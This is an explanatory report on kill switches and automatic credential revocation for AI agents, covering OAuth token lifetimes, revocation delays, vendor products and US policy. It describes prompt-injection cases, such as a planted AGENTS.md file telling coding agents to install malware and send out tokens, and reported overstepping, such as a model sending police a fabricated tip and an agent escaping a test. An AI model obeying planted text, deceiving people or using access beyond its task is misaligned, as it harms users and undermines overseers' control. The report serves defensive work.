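# Kill switches and automatic revocation of AI agents' credentials when their tool use looks abnormal

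## AI agents, their credentials and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and calls tools to complete a task. A tool can be a web search, a database query, an email account or a payment service. Most tools outside the agent's own machine require a credential, a secret or signed token that lets its holder use the service. People can therefore stop an agent by halting its program or disabling its credentials. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that ends its ability to act. Revocation invalidates a credential before it expires, and it can serve as a kill switch or as part of one. A person can order the revocation, or a rule can trigger it, for instance when an agent calls the same tool hundreds of times in a minute. Whether such a rule is a good idea depends largely on why agents make strange calls.

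### The loop, and where the credential comes in

An agent's model only produces text, and a host program around it does everything else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the host shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, the host executes the call, and the result can shape what the model does next. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) attributes this pattern to ReAct, an early framework that split tasks into repeated rounds of thought, action and observation. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, arguments and results in one session.

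Here is an invented trace. An accounts clerk asks an agent to pay invoice 4417 if it matches the order.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Credential presented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search mail for "invoice 4417" | One message with an attachment | The clerk's token for the mail service |
| 2 | Open the attachment | €1,840, order 902, bank account ending 31 | The same token |
| 3 | Look up order 902 | €1,840, goods delivered | The company's key for the order database |
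| 4 | Subtract the two amounts | 0 | None: the host does the sum itself |
| 5 | Pay €1,840 to the account ending 31 | Accepted | A token that the bank issued to the agent |

At step 5 the bank checks that the token is valid and covers payments. The bank cannot see steps 1 to 4, so it cannot know whether the clerk asked for this payment or what the attachment contained, and this missing information causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

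The model does not need to see any of these credentials. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying agents, describes vaults that hold the credentials and give callers only an opaque reference to them. Without a vault, a key may be stored in a configuration file that the agent can open with its file-reading tool.

### Keys, tokens and borrowed authority

An API key is the simplest credential. It is a fixed string that a service issues to an account, and anyone who has it can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service which receives a static key cannot determine whether the call came from the intended agent or a compromised host program, or whether an attacker induced it. They also rate keys poorly on revocation, which tends to be manual and irregular.

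Tokens are narrower and are usually issued through OAuth 2.0, a standard published by the internet's main standards body in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). OAuth gives an application limited access to a service, either on behalf of the data's owner or on its own behalf. The application first obtains a grant, such as a user's click on "allow". It exchanges the grant at an authorization server for an access token, a string that represents a particular scope of permission and usually lasts a short time. It then presents the access token to the service. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses only to obtain more access tokens. The application sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the service.

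Refresh tokens matter more for agents than for most software because agents can work for hours after the user has left. If an access token lasts one hour and a task takes six, the agent's host needs six access tokens in a row, five of them through refreshes. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, lists this among the problems of long-running tasks: the refreshing has to go on without the agent ending up with more access than the task needs. (It also means that cancelling one access token may achieve very little, a point for the account of revocation below.)

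An agent usually holds several credentials at once because each service issues its own. The five-step trace above needed three. Others can be out of sight. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. South notes that an MCP server must make its own authenticated request to the final service, such as Salesforce or GitHub, often by a custom method. The number of possible connections is also large. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's keys, service accounts, roles and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

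Some of the credentials belong to a person. In the trace, the agent read the clerk's mail with the clerk's own token. *AI Identity* treats this as a common result of applying OAuth to agents unmodified, where the agent either replays the user's token or gets a static key with far too much access. South observes that service logs often don't distinguish an agent's call from the user's own action. An on-behalf-of token is better because it carries the user's identity and the agent's identity in separate fields, which shows who acted and for whom. It doesn't show whether the action belonged to the task. Surapani and colleagues stress that a permission such as "send email" contains nothing about the recipient or the purpose.

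### Four ways to a bad tool call

A hijacked agent pursues an attacker's goal because of instructions planted in something it read. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the instructions in a web page, email, support ticket or file for an agent to fetch, rather than typing them to the model as in direct prompt injection. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports one proposal's explanation of the underlying weakness, which is that the model processes tool definitions and user instructions as the same sort of tokens, although they ought to carry different authority. Text from a web page enters the same stream of tokens.

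Coding agents commonly look for a file named AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for a project. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an October 2026 case in which the firm Forever Security found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. It directed the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Another firm, the security company Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

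The boundary of this category is less clear than it sounds. If the only thing wrong with the invoice in the trace is that it gives a fraudster's account number, this is ordinary invoice fraud, which would fool a human clerk too. If the attachment also contains a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to skip the order check and pay at once, it is an injection. An agent that reads the hidden line and ignores it has not been hijacked, though a filter that looks for suspicious text would still flag it.

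A confused agent repeats or misdirects actions through its own error, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent files a support ticket, and the ticket system creates it but sends the confirmation too late. The agent takes the timeout for a failure and tries again, and after 40 attempts there are 40 identical tickets. Hossain and colleagues list faulty API calls and unintended code execution among the irreversible results of model failures. A confused agent differs from a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider induces to misuse it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a type of confused deputy problem, so a confused deputy is usually what this report calls a hijacked agent.

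An agent can also overstep, going beyond its task or permissions although nobody directed it to. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, describes a series of unauthorized actions by agents in training or evaluation. In one case, on 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days. Unlike confusion, overstepping can involve entirely competent actions. For example, an agent that cannot open a database may find an administrator's password in an old script and log in with it, overstepping without making a technical mistake.

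In the last case, someone else obtains a copy of the agent's credential and uses it from another machine, while the agent itself does nothing. The AGENTS.md attack would have led to this if it had worked, because the planted file contained a request for session tokens, and whoever received them could have used them until they expired. An attack can therefore begin by hijacking an agent and continue with its stolen credentials, at which point shutting down the agent no longer helps.

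### Where the American agencies draw the line

On 16 October 2026, three United States agencies published the first joint government guidance on incidents of this sort. They were the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to set the task's scope or keep humans in oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

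The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or a backdoor built into the model count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

Overstepping is thus the central case of a control incident. Hijacking falls outside the definition, and the use of a stolen credential does too, because no agent acts. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from the older term "cybersecurity incident", in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers unprompted. A confused agent may or may not cause a control incident. Creating forty duplicate tickets doesn't count, because it compromises no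 control. But the definition doesn't require intent, so an agent that deletes records well outside its task by mistake could qualify if the action is significant.

This distinction makes sense for a laboratory, because a breach that nobody prompted is evidence about the model and its training, whereas a successful injection is evidence about an attacker and about the model's resistance to attack. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the voluntary practices may also apply to those who deploy them. The Mitiga executive objects that this leaves two gaps for a company that only uses agents. The definition omits injected agents, and the monitoring practice covers the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network but omits the identities, grants and API tokens through which a deployed agent does its work.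 Mitiga sells incident response, so the executive has an interest in the second point, but it is still a fair one for deployers. NIST may end up with separate guidance for the two kinds of event. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

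### What a responder sees first

Splitting failures by cause requires knowing the cause, which the log may not show. In step 5, for example, the bank's log might show a payment of €1,840 to an account ending 77, when the invoice gave one ending 31. The token was valid and the amount was normal. A hidden line in the attachment could have supplied the new account, or the agent could have mixed up two suppliers. The approved account could have been blocked, and the agent used another that nobody had cleared. Or a thief in another country could have sent the request with a copied token. The log entry can be the same in all four cases, apart from details such as the network address, which may reveal the thief but doesn't help distinguish the other three causes.

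The evidence that would tell them apart is in the trace, which records what the agent had read before the payment and whether it made the call at all. Responders often don't have the trace. The Mitiga executive notes that when an outside vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the trace and the customer has only the logs of its own systems. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies want operators to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct tool calls and reasoning. Even a full trace takes time to read, and the agent's own explanation of its conduct needs checking. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that existing incident response methods do not deal adequately with decision rationales that nobody can observe, and that responders may fail to grasp how far the damage extends and then suspend far more of the system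 than they need to.

Revoking the credential is the one early step that helps whether an agent has been hijacked, is confused, has overstepped, or has had its credential stolen. This is the best argument for automating revocation, but it holds only if the alarm is usually right. The later remedies differ. After a hijacking, someone has to find and remove the planted text, or the agent will read it again in its next session. A confused agent needs to be fixed, and an overstepping one needs narrower permissions. If the credential was stolen, nothing done to the agent itself will affect the thief.

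Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of hijacked sessions that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked and the other 990 are harmless, a detector that flags 8 of the hijacked sessions and 20 of the harmless ones has a recall of 80 per cent, a false positive rate of about 2 per cent and a precision of 29 per cent (8 of 28 alarms). This example leaves out confused and overstepping agents, which are neither hijacked nor harmless. Anyone who includes them in an evaluation has to state whether flagging an agent that files 40 duplicate tickets counts as a success or a mistake, because the detector's precision depends on that choice.

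## What counts as a kill switch, and who operates it

Revoking credentials helps against all four failures, but several products sold as kill switches do something else. One blocks the agent's access to its language model. Another stops the agent and cuts it off from the company network. A bill in the US Congress uses "kill switch" to mean a developer's power to switch off a whole model.

A kill switch, as defined earlier, has to be outside the agent. A line in the prompt telling the agent to stop when asked doesn't qualify, because the agent could ignore it or an attacker could override it. The switch also has to end the agent's ability to act, not just slow the agent down, which is harder than it looks.

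### What each control cuts

Suppose the accounts agent from the invoice example starts paying the wrong suppliers, and an operator ends its process at 14:10. The agent's host obtained a one-hour access token at 14:00 and keeps a refresh token, valid for another 30 days, in a vault. At 14:11, a supervisor program that restarts crashed services launches a new copy of the agent. Ending the process did not revoke the agent's credentials, so the new copy uses the refresh token and resumes the payments.

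The last column of this table gives the effect on the new copy if the operator had also applied each control at 14:10.

| Control | What it cuts | What keeps working | How to undo it | Effect on the new copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit | Calls above a set pace | Every call below that pace | It lifts as time passes | Works, but more slowly |
| Circuit breaker | All calls on one route, once they pass a limit | The process, its credentials, other routes | A timer or a person resets it | Waits for the reset, then works |
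| Session pause | The next step of one session | Other sessions, saved progress, credentials | Resume the session | Works, because it is a new session |
| Tool-level block | One tool, such as payments | All other tools | Unblock the tool | Reads mail but cannot pay |
| Ending the process | One running copy | Credentials, other copies, calls already sent | Start the agent again | Works |
| Identity block at a gateway | Everything the named agent sends through that gateway | Credentials, routes that avoid the gateway | Take the name off the list | Stops, if it has the same name and route |
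| Revocation | Requests that depend on that credential | The process, other credentials | Issue a new credential | Cannot renew its access |
| Model shutdown | Every agent that runs on the model | Credentials, agents on other models | The developer restarts the model | Stops, unless the host has a second model |

Rate limits and circuit breakers both count calls, but a rate limit blocks only the calls over the limit, while a circuit breaker blocks every call for a set time once it trips. If an agent makes 300 calls a minute for ten minutes, a rate limit of 60 a minute lets through 600 of the 3,000 calls. A circuit breaker that trips at 60 calls and then blocks everything for ten minutes lets through only 60. Because this breaker resets itself, it isn't a kill switch. It would be an automatic kill switch if only a person could reset it and it covered every route the agent uses. A breaker that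 keeps its count inside the agent's own process starts again from zero when that process restarts.

A session pause keeps the agent's place in the task, so a person can review an agent stopped at step 5 and let it continue from there. Ending the process may lose that place, and a restarted agent might then begin at step 1 and repeat a payment that already went through. Neither control takes back a call the agent has already sent.

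How well a tool-level block works depends on who applies it. If the host removes the payment tool from the list it shows the model, the model can no longer request it. But an agent that can run its own commands and read the bank token could still contact the bank directly. The bank can block that too by refusing the agent's requests.

Ending the process is therefore a kill switch only where nothing restarts the agent and nobody else holds its credentials. Only revocation or a refusal by the bank can stop a thief from using a stolen refresh token before it expires. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends time-bound credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". A refresh token that lasted eight hours instead of 30 days wouldn't have stopped the copy at 14:11, but it would have expired by the next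 morning.

### MuleSoft and CrowdStrike

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, separates detection and blocking into two policies. Administrators attach both to a model proxy, the gateway through which agents' requests reach a language model. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the Rogue Agent Detection policy monitors traffic and flags risky behaviour, and the Agent Kill Switch policy refuses requests from any agent that an administrator has quarantined. Both policies read the agent's identity from its signed token. An administrator must configure them to use the same field, or the flagged identity won't match the blocked one.

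The detection policy has built-in definitions for three anomalies: leaks of personal data, privilege escalation and prompt injection. An administrator who wants to catch rapid repetition has to write a custom rule. By default, the policy waits an hour before it alerts again about the same agent, anomaly and verdict (the minimum is 60 seconds). After an alert, the agent keeps working until somebody opens the review page, reads the history and chooses to quarantine it.

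A quarantined agent can't reach any model proxy that has the kill switch policy, so it has no model to choose its next call. This would stop the copy that starts at 14:11 if the copy presents the same identity and the company has applied the policy to every proxy it could use. The refresh token would stay valid, and a thief could use it at the bank without going through a model proxy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the product blocks any credentials the agent needs, but the documentation describes only blocking an identity's access to the model.

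In a blog post on the product, MuleSoft lists four scopes for a stop: one request, one session, one agent instance, or an entire tenant (a customer account). The company says that on most other platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to shut down the runtime it shares with others, which takes healthy agents offline and still needs several minutes. It also argues that acting early is rational when a stop is easy to reverse, because a false alarm then causes a few seconds of downtime.

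That figure holds only if somebody is there to notice the mistake. If an operator quarantines a harmless agent at 18:00 and nobody reviews the decision until 08:00, the agent has been wrongly quarantined for 14 hours. Restoring an agent also has no effect on the calls it made before the stop.

CrowdStrike, a security company whose sensor software runs on its customers' computers, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. When an authorized administrator triggers it, it stops the running agent, keeps the agent from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off the agent's access to the company network. The relaunch block would stop the supervisor program in the test case from restarting the agent, but only on the chosen machines. CrowdStrike describes no step that cancels the refresh token, so a thief outside the company network could keep using it.

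The company said the switch was available that day, but in the same announcement it described the stop as coming "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The part that ends the process on the machine where it runs was therefore not yet available.

CrowdStrike revokes access automatically in a different product. The company says that when its detection software finds signs that someone is manipulating a model beyond its authorized scope, a service called Continuous Identity automatically revokes the agent's access. CrowdStrike leaves stopping an agent completely to an administrator.

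According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the security firm Straiker lets users suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's product can act without a person when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

These controls are useful only once someone or something has picked out the right agent. Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of Mitiga, made this objection to CrowdStrike's launch in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Mitiga has a commercial interest here too, but the MuleSoft design supports his point. Its blocking policy just compares names against a list, and all the judgement goes into deciding which names belong there.

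### Manual, automatic and in between

Detecting the problem, stopping the agent and restarting it can each be manual or automatic, so a single label for the whole system doesn't show which steps a person performs. In MuleSoft's design, a rule detects the problem, and a person stops and restarts the agent. An ordinary circuit breaker does all three steps automatically.

The default when the person is slow or unsure is just as important. MuleSoft's flagged agent keeps running until someone acts. OpenAI uses the opposite default for its internal agents, according to Axios. An AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At five payments a minute, the accounts agent would still make 150 payments before that deadline. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

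Few organizations seem to block AI agents automatically when they exceed their scope. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a cloud security non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about what happens in such cases. 38 per cent said a human has to approve the action, and 24 per cent said it has to be logged. Only 11 per cent, or about 46 people if everyone answered the question, said their organization blocks it automatically.

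The alliance ran the survey online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the data. The three published shares add up to 73 per cent, and the rest are not explained in the announcement. The question was about blocking an action, which is a smaller step than stopping an agent or revoking its credentials, so the share of organizations that do either of those automatically could well be below 11 per cent.

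Other survey answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) suggest that a person can take a long time to respond. Fifty-nine per cent of organizations monitored their agents periodically. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered agents they didn't know about, although 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility. No approval rule applies to an agent that nobody has registered. Only 21 per cent had a formal process for decommissioning agents, so refresh tokens that outlive their processes are probably common.

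A later survey gives a higher figure for automation. *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that 32 per cent of organizations can automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. The survey appears to be the one of 202 IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates carried out for the vendor Cequence Security, described in IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Both results can be right, because the samples differ and the later figure covers what organizations can do rather than what they do by default.

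### The precedent in algorithmic trading

Trading firms have had to combine automatic stops with human restarts for years. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", which is a way to immediately withdraw some or all of their outstanding orders on every venue where they trade in an emergency.

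Despite its name, this only withdraws orders that are still waiting. It doesn't stop the algorithm, which could send new ones a moment later. Article 14 separately requires the firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. The agent products instead stop the agent and leave its pending actions in place. For the accounts agent, the equivalent of Article 12 would be a command that recalled every queued email and unsettled payment.

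Article 15(3) is closer to this report's subject. It requires firms to have "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times an algorithm has applied a strategy. After a number of repeats the firm sets in advance, the trading system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated staff member re-enables it.

For example, suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 100 shares once when a price drops, but a fault keeps it from registering its own purchases, so it buys again and again. With a limit of 20 purchases, it stops after buying 2,000 shares. Without the limit, it continues for as long as the price stays low. By the definitions above, this "throttle" is a kill switch that a rule operates and a person resets, not a rate limit. The same article separately requires a cap on the number of messages a firm sends.

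The regulation also requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. If a firm's controls block an order, the firm may still submit it, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. Once a year, the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A company with agents could copy all of these rules. The annual test would be especially useful because it would show whether a busy day sets off the kill switch.

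Trading firms and companies with agents face the same basic problem because their software acts faster than anyone can follow and can repeat one mistake indefinitely. Attribution is as important in trading as it is for agents, and a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Trading also has a counterpart to borrowed credentials, since some clients trade under an investment firm's trading code. The firm has to apply its own controls, separate from the client's, and be able to stop the client's orders or access, much as a bank does when it revokes an agent's token.

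The analogy with trading algorithms is weakest in defining a repeat. A trading strategy is a defined procedure, so a firm can count how often it runs. But an agent that calls the payment tool 200 times may be stuck on one invoice or working through 200 different ones, and a rule that counts loops has to tell these cases apart. Orders also pass through systems that the firm controls, whereas an agent may use a dozen services, each with its own credential. An overstepping agent might also search old scripts for an administrator's password, which a trading algorithm disabled by the throttle won't do.

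The regulation also requires people to monitor trading in real time whenever the firm is sending orders, so someone is available to re-enable a system. But a company whose agent works overnight may have nobody on duty to do this.

### The bills in Congress

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that uses "kill switch" for something much larger. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its software had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. But the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, so its drafting began before the disclosure.

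The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security write rules requiring the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut a model down entirely. The secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup system. After a serious incident, the secretary could order a company to take any of the required actions. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

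The bill's two thresholds exclude most companies that only use agents. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A manufacturer that runs an accounts agent on someone else's model is not covered, but a large software vendor that builds the model into its own product could be, because the bill includes systems that incorporate a covered model.

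The bill's definition of an incident is harder to apply. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Another, the "loss-of-control scenario", requires only that the system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a hijacked agent that sends €1,840 to a fraudster. But the bill excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", which might cover the escape of OpenAI's agent, since it happened during a security test, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent got out, but the bill is unclear on this.

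Shutting down the model would be a poor way to stop one company's misbehaving agent, because it would also stop every other customer's agents. IT Brew notes the danger to critical services that rely on a model. The shutdown would also leave the accounts agent's refresh token valid, so a host with a second model to fall back on could resume paying suppliers. The provision on suspending accounts is closer to what the company needs, since a developer could use it to cut off only the account through which the agent calls the model. That would work much like MuleSoft's quarantine, except that the developer would operate it instead of the customer.

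Neither bill appears to have become law. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing for passage of the House bill in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). IT Brew, writing after 28 September, described both that bill and the related Senate bill as proposals. The Senate bill, announced in September, would provide for an "emergency button" to help shut AI systems down. California is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel by executive order in September. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that the panel has to consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems as one option.

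## What revoking a credential does and how long it takes

Revoking a credential changes the issuer's records, but the agent can keep using each service until that service starts refusing its requests. Some services refuse the agent's next call, while others keep accepting the revoked token until it expires, which may be an hour or more later.

### From the alarm to the last refusal

Suppose a detector notices at 14:10 that the accounts agent is paying the wrong suppliers. Several things have to happen before every service refuses it:

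1. The detector raises an alarm.
2. A rule or a person decides to revoke.
3. A responder or a script works out which credentials the agent holds. The accounts agent has three, from three issuers.
4. The script asks each issuer to cancel its credential.
5. Each issuer marks the credential as invalid and copies the change to all its servers.
6. Each service refuses the agent's next request, because it has checked with the issuer, has received a notice or has found that the token is out of date.
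7. The requests that the services had already accepted run to their end.

The OAuth standard for the fourth step is RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). It defines a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server where the application sends the token and its own login details. The server checks the login, checks that it issued the token to this application, and invalidates the token. Under the standard, invalidation is immediate, but in practice some servers may receive the change before others, and implementers should keep that delay short.

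The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant. If a server doesn't support revoking access tokens, those tokens work until they expire. The accounts agent obtained a one-hour access token at 14:00, so if an operator revokes its refresh token at 14:11, the agent may still have access for 49 minutes. At five payments a minute, it could make 245 more payments.

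A script that automates revocation will appear to have worked even if it sends an outdated copy of the refresh token, because the server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid. If the server responds that it is unavailable, the application has to assume the token still exists and try again later. The safest check is whether the services refuse the agent's requests.

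The endpoint also accepts requests only from the application that received the token, so a separate security tool can't use it without the agent host's login details. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a fresh login before issuing more. The proposal is a February 2026 draft with an expiry date of 29 August, not a standard. If an agent works with the clerk's own tokens, revoking them all would also cut off the clerk's other applications.

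### Asking the issuer or trusting the token

Some access tokens are just reference numbers, so a service that receives one has to look up what it permits with the authorization server. Others are self-contained. They hold the user's identity, the permissions and the expiry time in a signed packet, often in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT), and the service can check the signature without contacting another server.

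A service that checks tokens with their issuer, the authorization server, usually does so by introspection. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, Richer (2015) describes how the service sends the token to the server, which replies whether the token is active. Before replying, the server must check whether the token has expired or been revoked, so a revoked token fails at the first call after the server updates its records.

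The reply for an inactive token should not include the reason. Without it, the agent's host may treat a refusal as an ordinary expiry and use its refresh token to get a new access token, as well-built software routinely does. Revoking only the access token would therefore interrupt the accounts agent for perhaps a second.

Sending a query for every call takes a lot of resources, so services often store the reply for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token can keep working during that time, and says highly sensitive systems can choose not to store replies at all. At four calls a second, a service that keeps each reply for 35 seconds makes only one query for every 140 calls, but up to 140 calls can get through after the revocation.

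A service can check a self-contained token without querying another system, which makes the check fast but the token hard to revoke. API Evangelist (2026) explains that a signature proves that a trusted issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer still stands by it. A service that checks only the signature and the contents will accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account. To revoke the token, the issuer has to get newer information to where the service checks it. Tying a token to one machine stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere, but it doesn't revoke the agent's access, because the agent on the right machine still has a valid token.

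To limit the damage, Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens that the application renews with a refresh token, so that the issuer can refuse the next renewal. With five-minute tokens, an agent loses access at most five minutes after the issuer cancels its refresh token. But a six-hour task then needs 72 access tokens instead of six one-hour ones, and a fault at the authorization server stops healthy agents within minutes.

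The other way is for the issuer to send notices to services. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote that revoking self-contained tokens immediately would require a non-standard exchange between issuer and service. The OpenID Foundation has since published the Shared Signals Framework, a common format for security notices between companies, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which defines specific notices, such as the end of a session. Microsoft calls its own version "continuous access evaluation". A service that receives such a notice can refuse a token before it expires, but both sides have to support the scheme. An internal database that an engineer recently connected to the agent probably doesn't support it.

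| How the service checks the token | How long a revoked access token can still work | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the issuer at every call | Until the issuer's own servers all have the change | One query per call |
| Asks the issuer and keeps the reply for 35 seconds | Up to 35 seconds longer | A short gap after each revocation |
| Reads a self-contained token that lasts one hour | Up to one hour | A long gap after each revocation |
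| Reads a self-contained token that lasts five minutes | Up to five minutes | Twelve times as many renewals |
| Reads a self-contained token and receives notices | Until the notice arrives, or until expiry if it never does | Both sides have to support the notices |

### Okta's three steps and the missing fourth

Okta sells software that manages logins and permissions, including those of AI agents. Its kill switch for agents is manual. As of June 2026, Okta told customers that policy violations, abnormal behaviour and runtime signals did not trigger it, and that automatic triggers were on the roadmap but not yet released.

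To use the switch, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator separately revokes them.

Suppose an administrator sees the alarm about the accounts agent at 14:12 and finishes the three steps at 14:15. The console now shows the agent as disabled, but its token from 14:00 still works until 15:00. Even explicit revocation will help only if the bank checks tokens with the issuer or receives its notices. If the company's other agents get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling that server will stop them too, each when its current token expires, which may be before the faulty agent loses access.

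According to Okta, customers who want a near-real-time response have to set up alerts in their security monitoring system and keep written instructions for the manual steps. A company could turn those instructions into a script, but it would then have to supply the detection rule and take responsibility for any false alarms.

### Why AWS saves the evidence first

Amazon Web Services (AWS) treats automatic revocation as the normal response. Its *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes an automated procedure for alarms above a chosen severity. The procedure first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role, the AWS identity that gives the agent its permissions. Finally, it broadcasts a quarantine event so that workflows that depend on the agent can switch to a fallback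 instead of failing.

The snapshot comes first because isolation can destroy evidence. An agent's working memory may hold the only copy of the web page that hijacked it, and that memory could be lost if the process crashes or restarts when every service suddenly refuses its requests. The deny-all policy also preserves more evidence than deleting the role would, because it removes the agent's permissions but leaves the role intact for investigators. AWS also lists stopping the process without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, which is how the accounts agent was able to resume its payments at 14:11.

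Taking the snapshot first leaves the agent with access while the snapshot runs. If that takes a minute, an agent making four calls a second can make 240 more calls. That may be acceptable for an agent that summarizes reports. For one that sends payments, it would make more sense to pause the process, save its memory and revoke the role while it can't act, or to revoke first and accept some loss of evidence. But if revocation comes first and the snapshot tool runs under the agent's own role, the deny-all policy would also block the snapshot.

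AWS says that this approach isolates agents "within minutes" of detection. This is a goal, and the guidance gives no measured time for any step, including how long a new deny policy takes to apply across AWS services. A company can measure that delay by having a test agent repeat a harmless call every second, attaching the policy, and counting the calls that still succeed afterward. AWS recommends testing the whole containment procedure every quarter, and the company could take this measurement then.

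### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that tracks the models running in its research infrastructure and stops them on command. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts one part of the delay, the time from a decision to intervene to the end of model output, at no more than 35 seconds.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which works much like introspection but checks a job instead of a token. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. The code sends this identifier with every request for model output, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before it answers. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and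 the engines deny the job's further requests.

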